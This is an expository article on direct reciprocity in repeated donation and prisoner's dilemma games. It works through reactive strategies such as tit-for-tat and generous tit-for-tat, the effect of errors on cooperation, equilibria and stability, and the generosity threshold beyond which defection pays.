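# Reciprocity and generosity in repeated social dilemmas: fixed points and stability against defectors

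## What do reciprocity and generosity mean in a repeated social dilemma?

A social dilemma is a situation in which people who each pursue their own interest end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. Trading favours, sharing work and keeping to an arms agreement can all take this form. When the same people meet repeatedly, each can decide whether to help based on what the other did last time, which game theorists call direct reciprocity. They define a family of strategies by two probabilities, that of returning help (reciprocity) and that of helping someone who has just refused to help (generosity). Tit-for-tat is the best known of these strategies. Much of the theory is about which of them do well, where a population that learns or evolves settles, and whether cooperation survives once players who never help appear.

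### The donation game

The simplest model is the donation game. Two players decide, each without knowing the other's choice, whether to help. Helping (cooperating) costs the helper c and gives the partner a larger benefit b. Refusing (defecting) costs nothing and gives nothing. In one version that Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, describes, the donor pays one dollar and the recipient gets three, so b = 3 and c = 1. The payoffs to the player who chooses the row are then:

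| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

A defector earns 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects. Defecting earns 1 more either way because it avoids the cost of cooperating, so a player who cares only about their own payoff can defect without guessing what the partner will do. Two such players earn 0 each, although both would earn 2 by cooperating.

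The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, which has four payoffs, traditionally written as follows: T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S, and here the values are 3, 2, 0 and −1. The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from an early 1950s story in which a prosecutor questions two suspects separately. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, each serves seven years, and if neither does, each serves one.

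In the donation game, defecting always gains c, whatever the partner does. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous, it gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) calls games with a constant gain like this additive. In an additive game, a player's total payoff depends only on how often each side cooperates, not on which choices coincide. With b = 3 and c = 1, someone who cooperates in 60% of rounds with a partner who cooperates in 80% earns 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.8 per round.

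### What repetition changes

Playing several rounds is not enough by itself to sustain cooperation. If both players know that the sixth round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, since no retaliation can follow. Both will then defect in round six whatever happens in round five, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round five either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

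The argument for always defecting depends on the game having a known end. Sigmund instead has someone throw a die after each round and stops the game on a six. The game then lasts six rounds on average, and in any round a player can expect five more. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and never again afterwards. Defecting now brings 3 instead of 2, a gain of 1, but forfeits 2 per round over an expected five rounds, a loss of 10, so cooperating is better. But constant defection is still the best reply to a partner who always cooperates or always defects. The repeated game therefore has no strategy that is best against every partner, whereas defection is always the best reply in a single round.

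If each round is followed by another with probability w, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w). The closer w is to 1, the more future cooperation a defector puts at risk. Much of the theory takes the limit in which the game never ends and compares average payoffs per round.

### From reciprocal altruism to probabilities

The biologist Robert Trivers established reciprocity in evolutionary theory with *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971). His model shows how natural selection can work against cheaters, individuals who do not reciprocate. Trivers applied it to cleaning symbioses (in which one animal removes parasites from another), the warning cries of birds and human dealings. The animal cases have been hard to establish. Looking back four decades later, Sigmund found few undisputed examples of tit-for-tat-like behaviour outside the primates, but overwhelming evidence of reciprocity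 in humans.

Around 1980 Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton reported 14 submitted entries in the first tournament and 62 in the second. Tit-for-tat (TFT), submitted by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, won both. TFT, the simplest entry in the first tournament, cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous round.

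The win surprised many people because a TFT player never finishes a match ahead of the partner. The player either ties or trails by T − S, which is 4 points in the donation game above. TFT had the highest total over all matches because it sustained long runs of mutual cooperation with many different partners. In the first tournament, the eight entries that were never the first to defect took the top eight places.

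Tit-for-two-tats, a more lenient rule than tit-for-tat, defects only after the other player has defected twice in a row. It would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it, but when someone submitted it to the second, it finished outside the top twenty. How much this kind of generosity helps seems to depend on who else is playing, which is a reason not to generalize from either result.

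The tournament programs also carried out their moves perfectly, whereas living players make mistakes, and a single mistake between two TFT players can start a run of alternating retaliation that lowers both players' payoffs. Martin Nowak argued in *Stochastic strategies in the prisoner's dilemma* (1990) that biological interactions always contain some noise, so probabilistic strategies suit them better than deterministic ones. The review article *Evolutionary games on graphs* traces the description of strategies by two probabilities to papers that Nowak and Sigmund published in 1989. Even within this small family of strategies, Nowak and Sigmund found stable mixtures, several equilibria in the same game, and populations that cycle without settling (*Game Dynamical Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma*).

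### The square of reactive strategies

A reactive strategy depends only on the partner's last move. It is written (p, q), where reciprocity, p, is the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and generosity, q, is the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. A player using (0.9, 0.3) cooperates nine times in ten after the partner cooperates and three times in ten after the partner defects. The difference r = p − q, here 0.6, is the strategy's responsiveness, which measures how much the partner's last move matters. Terms vary between authors. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call q forgiveness and r the degree of reciprocity, while Sigmund at one point calls p gratitude.

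Since p and q both lie between 0 and 1, every reactive strategy is a point in a square, with p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical. The bottom left corner, (0, 0), is always defect (ALLD), the top right, (1, 1), is always cooperate (ALLC), and the bottom right, (1, 0), is TFT. The top left, (0, 1), is reverse tit-for-tat, which answers cooperation with defection and defection with cooperation. The lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* label it "contrarian".

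On the diagonal from ALLD to ALLC, p = q, so players ignore what their partner did and responsiveness is 0. At the midpoint, they cooperate with probability 1/2. Responsiveness rises to 1 at the TFT corner and falls to −1 at reverse tit-for-tat.

On the right-hand edge of the square, p = 1, so players always return cooperation. The strategies on this edge above TFT, (1, q) with q > 0, are called generous tit-for-tat (GTFT). A player using (1, 0.2), for instance, forgives one defection in five. A population can safely raise q only up to the generosity threshold, 1 − c/b, which is 2/3 when b = 3 and c = 1. Sigmund reserves the name generous tit-for-tat for the strategy with q exactly at this threshold, while the looser usage covers the whole edge above TFT.

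The pair (p, q) can also account for mistakes. The error rate ε is the probability that a player does the opposite of what they intended. With ε = 0.01, a TFT player in effect plays (0.99, 0.01), and every other strategy on the border of the square also moves slightly inwards. Wolfe and Plotkin account for errors by restricting p and q to values between ε and 1 − ε. The pair leaves out the opening move, but with errors this doesn't matter in a long game, because the influence of the first round fades as the players react to one another.

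### Residents, mutants and equilibria

Suppose the members of a large population meet in pairs to play the repeated game, and strategies with higher payoffs spread, either because payoff represents offspring or because players copy those who do better. The resident is the strategy nearly everyone uses, and a mutant is a rare new strategy, such as ALLD when one player uses it among a thousand TFT players. Let π(X, Y) be the average payoff per round of an X player who meets a Y player. Both residents and rare mutants play almost all their games against the resident X, so whether a mutant M can spread depends mainly on how π(M, X) compares with π(X, X).

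X is a Nash equilibrium if π(X, X) ≥ π(M, X) for every M, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to switch. ALLD is a Nash equilibrium because cooperating with someone who never cooperates only lowers your payoff. A partner strategy is a Nash equilibrium whose users also cooperate fully with each other, such as TFT when nobody makes mistakes. Repeated games have a great many equilibria. Wolfe and Plotkin point to the folk theorem, by which nearly any payoff no worse than what a player can secure alone is the payoff of some equilibrium, provided the game goes on long enough. We therefore can't infer much about whether a population will ever adopt a strategy from the fact that it is an equilibrium.

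The definition also allows ties, and a mutant that ties with the resident may still spread. In 1973 the biologist John Maynard Smith and the population geneticist George Price dealt with this by defining an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). X is an ESS if, for every mutant M, one of two things holds:

- π(X, X) > π(M, X), so the mutant does worse against residents than they do against each other; or
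- π(X, X) = π(M, X) and π(X, M) > π(M, M), so the mutant ties against residents, but residents do better against mutants than mutants do among themselves.

Defection is evolutionarily stable in a single round of the donation game because a defector earns 0 against other defectors, while a lone cooperator among them earns −1.

The strategy (2/3, 1/3) is a Nash equilibrium but not an ESS, because ALLD can invade it. Two players who use the strategy cooperate half the time in the long run and earn 1 per round each. An ALLC mutant also earns 3 × 2/3 − 1 = 1 against these residents. But the residents earn 3 − 2/3 = 7/3 against the mutant, while ALLC players earn only 2 against each other, so the tie-breaking condition holds and ALLC does not spread. An ALLD mutant also earns 3 × 1/3 = 1 against the residents, but here the condition fails, because the residents lose 1/3 per round against the mutant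 while ALLD players earn 0 against each other.

Both mutants tie because each act of cooperation against this strategy costs 1 and raises the chance of a benefit worth 3 by one third, so the expected benefit equals the cost. Every opponent therefore earns the same payoff against it, and a strategy with this property is called an equalizer.

### Two meanings of "fixed point"

Evolutionary game theorists use "fixed point" in two senses. One is a fixed strategy, a point (p, q) in the square such that, when everyone uses it, selection favours no mutant that differs from it slightly. The equalizer (2/3, 1/3) is an example, since every mutant, however different, earns the same against it as the residents do.

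A fixed mixture is a composition of the population, such as 30% ALLD and 70% TFT, that selection leaves unchanged. The usual model is the replicator equation. If x is the share of players with a given strategy, then

dx/dt = x × (payoff of that strategy − average payoff in the population).

Shares stop changing when all the strategies present earn the same.

In Sigmund's die game, for example, two TFT players earn 12 each on average over a whole game, and two defectors get nothing. When a TFT player meets a defector, the TFT player loses 1 and the defector gains 3 on average. If a share x of the population uses TFT, a TFT player expects 12x − (1 − x) = 13x − 1 and a defector expects 3x. These are equal at x = 1/10, where everyone expects 0.3, so a population with 10% TFT is a fixed mixture.

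A fixed point is stable only if the population stays close to it after a small disturbance. The mix of 10% TFT players and 90% defectors is an unstable fixed point. At 11% TFT, TFT players expect a payoff of 0.43 and defectors 0.33, so TFT spreads until the defectors are gone. At 9%, the payoffs are 0.17 and 0.27, and TFT dies out. A population made up entirely of ALLC players is also unstable. It is fixed under the replicator equation because there is no other strategy to copy, but a single defector, who earns 3 per round while the others earn 2, is enough to start its collapse.

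Fixed points can also be neutral. When nobody makes mistakes, TFT and ALLC players all cooperate and earn 2 per round, so every mixture of the two is fixed. After a disturbance, selection neither restores the old proportions nor pushes them further away. The proportions change by chance, which biologists call neutral drift, and the population can consist mostly of ALLC players by the time the next defector appears.

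## How do the two probabilities determine what players earn?

Payoffs in the donation game depend only on how often each player cooperates, so the long-run cooperation rates of two reactive strategies determine what they earn against each other. Each rate depends on the other because each player responds to the partner's last move, but we can solve for both with a little algebra.

### From probabilities to cooperation rates

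Suppose player 1 uses (p, q) and player 2 uses (p′, q′), with responsiveness r = p − q and r′ = p′ − q′. If player 2 cooperated in the last round with probability x′, player 1 cooperates in this round with probability

p x′ + q (1 − x′) = q + r x′.

So player 1 has a base rate of q and adds up to r more, depending on how often player 2 cooperates. In the long run both rates normally settle, which means that

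x = q + r x′ and x′ = q′ + r′ x.

Putting the expression for x′ into the equation for x gives x = q + r q′ + r r′ x, and therefore

x = (q + r q′) / (1 − r r′).

Swapping the players' roles gives x′ = (q′ + r′ q) / (1 − r r′). Player 1 earns b x′ − c x per round and player 2 earns b x − c x′.

For example, if player 1 uses (0.9, 0.3) and player 2 uses (0.7, 0.2), then r = 0.6, r′ = 0.5 and 1 − r r′ = 0.7. Their cooperation rates are x = (0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2)/0.7 = 0.6 and x′ = (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3)/0.7 = 0.5. With b = 3 and c = 1, player 1 earns 3 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 and player 2 earns 3 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.3. In any pair, the player who cooperates less earns more, because the difference between their payoffs is b + c times the difference between their cooperation rates.

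A reactive player cooperates at rate p with someone who always cooperates and at rate q with someone who never does. In *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, LaPorte and Nowak (2023) interpret the difference, r = p − q, as responsiveness. The equation x = q + r x′, where x is the player's long-run cooperation rate and x′ is the partner's, also holds when the partner's strategy is not reactive. Lesigang and colleagues prove that a reactive player's long-run behaviour depends only on how often the partner cooperates, however many past rounds the partner considers. Someone who cooperates half the time by tossing a coin gets the same long-run response as someone who strictly alternates.

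### When the first move matters

The formula leaves out the first round. In the example, if both players start by cooperating, player 1's chance of cooperating is 1 in round 1, 0.72 in round 3 and 0.636 in round 5. If both start by defecting, the chances in those rounds are 0, 0.42 and 0.546. Both sequences approach 0.6, because the distance from 0.6 is multiplied by r r′ = 0.3 every two rounds.

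The effect of the opening moves therefore fades whenever r r′ lies strictly between −1 and 1. This is always the case unless each player uses exactly TFT or reverse tit-for-tat.

When TFT plays TFT without errors, the two equations reduce to x = x′ and x′ = x, so any rate the two players share solves them, and the formula becomes 0/0. Their earnings then depend on their first moves. If both cooperate in the first round, they cooperate forever and earn 2 each per round. If both defect, they earn nothing. If one cooperates and the other defects, each player alternates between receiving 3 and −1, for an average of 1 per round.

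Reverse tit-for-tat has the same problem against itself. If both players open with the same move, they switch together between cooperation and defection, but if they open differently, one cooperates forever while the other defects forever. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, set the cooperation rate to 1/2 in both cases so that they can describe a strategy without its opening move. Errors remove this problem for reactive strategies and, as *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) explains, also for a larger class.

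### The Markov chain behind the formula

A fuller derivation follows the outcome of each round. There are four possible outcomes, CC, CD, DC and DD, with player 1's move first. Under reactive strategies, the last outcome fixes both players' chances of cooperating next:

| Last round | Player 1 cooperates with probability | Player 2 cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|
| CC | p | p′ |
| CD | q | p′ |
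| DC | p | q′ |
| DD | q | q′ |

The players choose independently, so the chance of each next outcome is the product of the two players' chances of making the moves that produce it. After CD, for example, DC follows with probability (1 − q)p′. These chances depend only on the current outcome, so the sequence of outcomes is a Markov chain. With errors, the shares of rounds that end in each outcome approach fixed values, v(CC), v(CD), v(DC) and v(DD), which another round of play would leave unchanged.

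In any prisoner's dilemma, player 1 earns R v(CC) + S v(CD) + T v(DC) + P v(DD) per round. With b = 3 and c = 1, this is

2 v(CC) − v(CD) + 3 v(DC) = 3 [v(CC) + v(DC)] − [v(CC) + v(CD)].

The first bracket is how often player 2 cooperates and the second is how often player 1 does, so the payoff is again b x′ − c x. The four shares combine into two rates because the game is additive, which here means that R + P = T + S. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) calls this condition equal gains from switching. Both sums are 2 in the donation game. With Axelrod's payoffs, R + P is 4 and T + S is 5, so the condition fails.

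Two players who each cooperate in half the rounds illustrate what the condition does. They might cooperate in the same rounds or take turns cooperating. In the donation game they average 1 each either way. With Axelrod's payoffs they average 2 each if they cooperate in the same rounds and 2.5 if they take turns. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) gives the payoff formula for Axelrod's payoffs as 1 + 4x′ − x − x x′, taken from Nowak and Sigmund's work. The product x x′ stands for the rounds in which both cooperate, and the donation game's formula has no such term.

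Multiplying the rates works because, with errors, the moves of two reactive players in the same round become independent in the long run. Each player responds only to the other's previous move, so any link between their simultaneous moves shrinks by a factor of r r′ every round.

### What a strategy earns against itself

When everyone uses the same strategy, the cooperation rate simplifies to

x = q / (1 − r) = q / (q + (1 − p)),

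and each player earns (b − c)x. LaPorte and Nowak call this rate the strategy's cooperativity. It depends on how q compares with 1 − p, the chance of failing to return cooperation. A pair cooperates half the time if the two are equal, and almost always if q is many times larger.

So far p and q are the probabilities that players actually cooperate. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, convert an intended probability p into an actual one with the formula (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where ε is the error rate. The second term is there because a player who intends to defect may cooperate by mistake. Nowak and Sigmund point out that a player with an actual p of 0.95 may defect on purpose 5% of the time, or may always intend to cooperate and fail 5% of the time, and that payoffs are the same in both cases.

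With a 1% error rate, two TFT players in effect play (0.99, 0.01), so they cooperate at a rate of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01) = 1/2 and earn 1 each. A generous strategy that forgives defections with probability 1/2 becomes (0.99, 0.5), because errors in the two directions cancel at that probability. Two of these players cooperate at a rate of 0.5/0.51, or about 98%, and earn about 1.96 each.

Without errors, the two pairs would earn the same, 2 each, provided the TFT players opened by cooperating. If one move in a hundred is an error, the generous pair earns 2% less and the TFT pair 50% less.

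### How one mistake spreads

Suppose player 1 defects by mistake in round 3. The table below shows what happens between two TFT players and then between two generous players, assuming no further mistakes.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT, player 1 | C | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| TFT, player 2 | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| GTFT, player 1 | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |
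| GTFT, player 2 | C | C | C | D | C | C | C |

In round 4, TFT player 2 copies the defection, while player 1 copies player 2's cooperation from round 3 and returns to cooperating. They swap moves in round 5 and keep alternating, so exactly one of them defects in each round. Nowak and Sigmund credit Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein with making this observation in 1984.

The alternation lasts until one of the players makes another mistake, which takes about 50 rounds on average at a 1% error rate. Either player is equally likely to make it. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by accident, full cooperation resumes. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by accident, both defect until the next error. Over a long game the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four outcomes, as it would if both players chose their moves by tossing a coin.

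When two generous players meet, each defection has an even chance of being forgiven, so the chance that the retaliation is still going halves with every round. In the table, player 2 retaliates in round 4 and player 1 forgives in round 5, but player 2 might have forgiven player 1 in round 4. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) contains a proof that play returns to full cooperation after any error for a wider class of strategies, including some that also use the player's own last move. The proof assumes that both players sometimes forgive and that neither lets the partner earn more than they would from mutual cooperation.

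Each defection raises the partner's chance of defecting in the next round by r. One mistake therefore leads, on average, to r extra defections in the next round, r² in the round after that, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − r) defections including the mistake itself. This total is about 2 for (0.99, 0.5), where r is 0.49, and 50 for (0.99, 0.01), where r is 0.98. With mistakes in 1% of moves, the generous players defect about 2% of the time and the TFT players 50% of the time.

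### Why a little noise is enough

Making fewer mistakes does not help two TFT players cooperate more often. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, r rises from 0.98 to 0.998, and the average chain of defections grows from 50 to 500. Mistakes are ten times rarer, but each causes ten times as many defections, so the players still cooperate exactly half the time.

*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that TFT's performance collapses at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity, which a player can do without risking exploitation. According to Grim, any amount of noise eventually reduces the payoff of two TFT players to that of two players who choose at random, which in Axelrod's game is 2.25 per round instead of 3.

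In the square of strategies, all strategies with the same cooperativity lie on a straight line through the TFT corner, with a different line for each cooperation rate from 0 to 1. So near the corner, tiny differences in p and q separate strategies that almost always cooperate with themselves from strategies that almost never do. Errors that are equally likely in both directions move TFT along the line for a cooperation rate of one half.

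The coin-toss result depends on the kind of error. Suppose attempts to help sometimes fail but nobody helps by accident, which seems at least as realistic in many settings. TFT then becomes (0.99, 0), and two such players eventually stop cooperating for good, because once both have defected, neither ever helps again. Two players using (0.99, 0.5) still cooperate 98% of the time.

Players may also misread what the partner did. For TFT, misreading 1% of moves has the same effect as misplaying 1% of them. Misreading harms a generous player less than misplaying does, because they forgive some of the defections they wrongly perceive. Two players with q = 0.5 forgive half of these and would cooperate about 99% of the time.

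But the collapse takes time. If two TFT players with a 1% error rate both cooperate in the first round, their chance of cooperating then moves only 2% of the remaining distance towards one half each round. Over 200 rounds, the length of a match in Axelrod's first tournament, they would cooperate about 62% of the time and earn about 1.25 per round. If a die roll decided when the game ended, and it lasted six rounds on average, they would cooperate about 95% of the time. Molander's result is about long relationships. In short ones, the opening move can matter more than occasional errors.

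### How much generosity repairs the damage

Very little forgiveness is needed when errors are rare. The next table gives the long-run payoff per round of two players who both intend to play (1, q), at two error rates:

| Intended q | Payoff with 1% errors | Payoff with 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (TFT) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.33 | 1.83 |
| 0.1 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 1 (ALLC) | 1.98 | 2.00 |

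Forgiving one defection in ten recovers most of the loss at either error rate. More generosity than that adds little when both players mean to cooperate. As errors become rarer, the payoff approaches the full 2 with any fixed amount of generosity, but stays at 1 with TFT. Baek and colleagues use the term self-cooperator for a strategy that approaches full cooperation with itself in this way.

Only one member of a pair has to be generous. With 1% errors, the payoff formula gives the following averages to the strategy in each row when it meets the strategy in each column, with GTFT at q = 0.5:

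| | ALLD | TFT | GTFT | ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 2.96 |
| TFT | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.95 | 1.99 |
| GTFT | −0.47 | 1.91 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| ALLC | −0.96 | 1.95 | 1.97 | 1.98 |

A TFT player earns 1.95 with a generous partner, nearly twice as much as with another TFT player, because the generous partner ends the cycle of retaliation. The generous partner earns slightly less, 1.91, but still far more than two TFT players earn with each other.

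Generosity lowers a player's earnings most against a persistent defector (ALLD). A TFT player gives ALLD almost nothing and breaks even, while a generous player helps about half the time and loses 0.47 per round. The generous player reacts only to the last move, so it cannot tell a slip from a deliberate defection. At q = 0.5, the defector earns 1.50 per round, less than the 1.96 it would have earned by cooperating.

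## How generous can a strategy be before defection pays?

A defector earns more from a generous partner than from a strict one. If the partner forgives often enough, the defector earns more than a cooperator would. We can find out when that happens by comparing the payoff a player gives up by cooperating once with the payoff this brings back in the next round.

### The return on one act of cooperation

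Suppose a player's partner uses the reactive strategy (p, q). Cooperating now lowers the player's payoff by c. In the next round, the partner cooperates with probability p instead of q, which raises the player's expected benefit by br, where r = p − q. The partner remembers only one round, so the player's move has no effect on the partner after that. Cooperating is therefore better if r > c/b, defecting is better if r < c/b, and the two are equally good if r = c/b. This holds in every round, whatever has happened before.

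With b = 3 and c = 1, the critical value of r is 1/3. Cooperating once against (0.9, 0.3) gives up 1 and brings back 1.8. Cooperating once against (0.6, 0.4) brings back only 0.6, so the best reply is to always defect.

A player who cooperates at rate y receives help at rate q + r y, so over a long game they earn

b(q + r y) − c y = b q + (b r − c) y

per round. The term b q is what the partner gives away regardless, and the rest is what the player's own cooperation adds. The payoff rises or falls in a straight line with y, so no clever pattern of cooperating and defecting can beat both ALLC and ALLD.

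For generous strategies (1, q), responsiveness is 1 − q, so more generosity means a smaller return on cooperating. The table gives the payoffs of three kinds of opponent for b = 3 and c = 1:

| Strategy | Return on an act costing 1 | ALLD earns | Cooperating half the time earns | ALLC earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| (1, 2/3) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2 |

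Residents who use (1, q) earn 2 with each other. A lone defector among them does worse than they do at q = 0.5, equally well at q = 2/3 and better at q = 0.8. In general, ALLD earns bq and the residents earn b − c, so a defector does no better than the residents as long as q is at most 1 − c/b. This threshold depends only on the ratio of cost to benefit. It is 0.9 if the benefit is ten times the cost, and 1/3 if the benefit is one and a half times the cost.

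Below the threshold, the partner has no incentive to defect, and in that sense Molander is right that generosity need not invite exploitation. A partner who defects anyway, out of habit or by miscalculation, still harms the generous player.

In *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematician Ethan Akin calls a cooperative strategy good if its user earns the full reward whenever the opponent does. With q below 2/3, (1, q) is good, because only an opponent who cooperates in the long run can earn 2. At the threshold, q = 2/3, it is no longer good, because ALLD also earns 2 while the generous player loses 2/3 per round. The strategy is still a Nash equilibrium, since the defector gains nothing by defecting, but the defector loses nothing either.

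### Three classes of equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, the residents already treat each other in the way that pays best against their strategy. Since two residents cooperate at rate q/(1 − r), the donation game has three kinds:

- If r > c/b, the best reply is to cooperate always, so the residents must cooperate fully with each other. This requires p = 1, which leaves the partner strategies (1, q) with q below 1 − c/b.
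- If r < c/b, the best reply is never to cooperate, so the residents must never cooperate with each other. This requires q = 0, which leaves the strategies (p, 0) with p below c/b. They are known as defectors, and ALLD is one of them.
- If r = c/b, every reply earns the same. These are the equalizers, and all of them are equilibria.

On the unit square with b = 3 and c = 1, the partners lie on the right-hand edge, from TFT at (1, 0) to (1, 2/3). The defectors lie on the bottom edge, from ALLD at (0, 0) to (1/3, 0). The equalizers form the line from (1/3, 0) to (1, 2/3), so each end of this line belongs to two classes. Partners earn 2 with each other and defectors earn 0. Equalizers earn 3q, which rises from 0 to 2 along their line.

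The defectors include strategies that return cooperation up to a third of the time. A player using (0.3, 0) sometimes returns cooperation, but two such players never start cooperating with each other, and no one would gain by starting.

Everywhere else on the square, some mutant does better than the residents. Residents who use (0.9, 0.3) cooperate with each other 75% of the time and earn 1.5, but an ALLC mutant earns 1.7 against them. Residents who use (0.9, 0), on the bottom edge just to the left of TFT, end up defecting against each other and earn nothing, while an ALLC mutant would again earn 1.7. If the residents are too generous, as at (1, 0.8) or ALLC, an ALLD mutant does better than they do.

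LaPorte and Nowak express this in one inequality. With b scaled to 1, a mutant does better than the residents only if (r − c)(s′ − s) > 0, where r is the residents' responsiveness and s and s′ are the cooperativity of the residents and the mutants. Only more cooperative mutants have an advantage when r is above the critical value, and only less cooperative ones do when it is below. They call the part of the square where r is above the critical value the cooperative region. It is the triangle around TFT, which takes up 2/9 of the square when b = 3 and c = 1.

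In *Stochastic strategies in the prisoner's dilemma*, Nowak found all the Nash equilibria among the strategies (p, q) for an endlessly repeated game in which the first move does not matter. Nowak also showed that a strategy must have p = 1 to be stable against invasion by selection. The donation game shows why, at least for strategies that cooperate with themselves some of the time. If p < 1 and r > c/b, the residents do not fully cooperate, and mutants that cooperate more earn more. If r = c/b, every mutant ties with the residents, so selection does not keep mutants out. If r < c/b, less cooperative mutants do better. Nowak also divided the strategies into a region where selection increases cooperation and a region where less cooperative strategies can invade. In the donation game, the line of equalizers separates the two.

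Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) proved in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* that, in a wide range of games and for any payoff π between two limits, some equalizer strategy based only on the last round holds every opponent's payoff to exactly π. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the limits are 0 and 2, and the reactive strategy that does this has p = (π + 1)/3 and q = π/3. For example, a player who wants every opponent to earn 1.5 can use (5/6, 1/2). The player's own payoff still depends on how often the opponent cooperates.

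Two players who both use equalizers are in equilibrium, but Boerlijst and colleagues pointed out that neither player gains or loses by changing strategy alone. If both change, they are likely to end up out of equilibrium.

### When the game is not additive

In a game that is not additive, the gain from defecting and the loss from retaliation depend on which moves coincide, and the threshold then has two parts:

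min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

The lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* give this as the optimal level of generosity. Each part prevents a different way of exploiting a player who uses (1, q).

The second part rules out ALLD. A constant defector earns T when its partner forgives, which happens with probability q, and P otherwise. Its average payoff, P + q(T − P), must not exceed R, so q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

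The first part ensures that a player cannot gain by alternating between cooperating and defecting. An alternator always defects just after cooperating, so the partner cooperates in that round and the alternator earns T. In the next round, the alternator cooperates while the partner responds to the defection, so the alternator earns R with probability q and S otherwise. The average over the two rounds, [T + qR + (1 − q)S]/2, must not exceed R either, so q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

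With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limit is 2/4 = 1/2 for ALLD and 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 for the alternator, so the threshold is the lower value, 1/3. At q = 0.4, ALLD earns 2.6, less than the residents' 3, but an alternator earns 3.1. Checking only ALLD would wrongly suggest that the strategy is safe. Boerlijst and colleagues accordingly describe GTFT in this game as answering only two-thirds of defections with defection.

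The two limits have the same form, since (R − P)/(T − P) equals 1 − (T − R)/(T − P). Defecting on a cooperator gains T − R. If the partner retaliates, the defector's payoff in the next round falls by R − S if it cooperates, or by T − P if it defects again. The smaller loss sets the threshold. In Axelrod's game this is R − S, which is 3, while T − P is 4. The lecture notes also list a game with T = 6, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0. There R − S is 4 and T − P is 3, so ALLD sets the threshold, which is again 1/3. In the donation game both losses equal b, and both limits are 1 − c/b.

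Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, proved that a player facing a reactive strategy always has a best reply that is deterministic and depends only on the player's own last move. There are four such replies: always cooperating (ALLC), always defecting (ALLD), repeating one's last move, and switching every round (the alternator). Repeating one's last move amounts to ALLC or ALLD, and ALLC earns exactly R against (1, q), so the only deviations to check are ALLD and the alternator. With longer memory, there are more patterns to check.

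Reactive equalizers do not exist in Axelrod's game, because the loss from retaliation depends on the punished player's next move. An equalizer in this game must also depend on its own last move. One strategy given by Boerlijst and colleagues' formula holds every opponent to 3 points per round on average. It always cooperates after the opponent cooperates. After the opponent defects, it cooperates with probability 1/3 if it cooperated in that round and 2/3 if it defected. Against ALLD it ends up cooperating half the time, so ALLD earns (5 + 1)/2 = 3.

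### When the game may end

If another round follows only with probability δ (often written w), the partner may never get the chance to respond. The expected return on an act of cooperation falls from b r to δ b r, so cooperating increases a player's payoff only if r is greater than c/(δb). The threshold on q for the strategy (1, q) becomes 1 − c/(δb).

Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, derive the same threshold from what ALLD earns. If the residents open by cooperating, the defector receives b for certain in the first round and with probability q in each later round. This averages (1 − δ + δq)b per round, compared with b − c for the residents. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold depends on the length of the game as follows:

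| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Generosity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 5/6 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.66 |
| 1 | endless | 0.67 |

In Sigmund's die game, where δ is 5/6, a defector facing (1, 0.6) collects 3 in the first round and an average of 1.8 in each of the five further rounds it can expect. The total is 12, which is what each of two cooperators earns. If δ is below c/b, not even TFT can make cooperation worthwhile. Once players expect a hundred rounds, the chance that the game will end hardly affects how generous a strategy can be.

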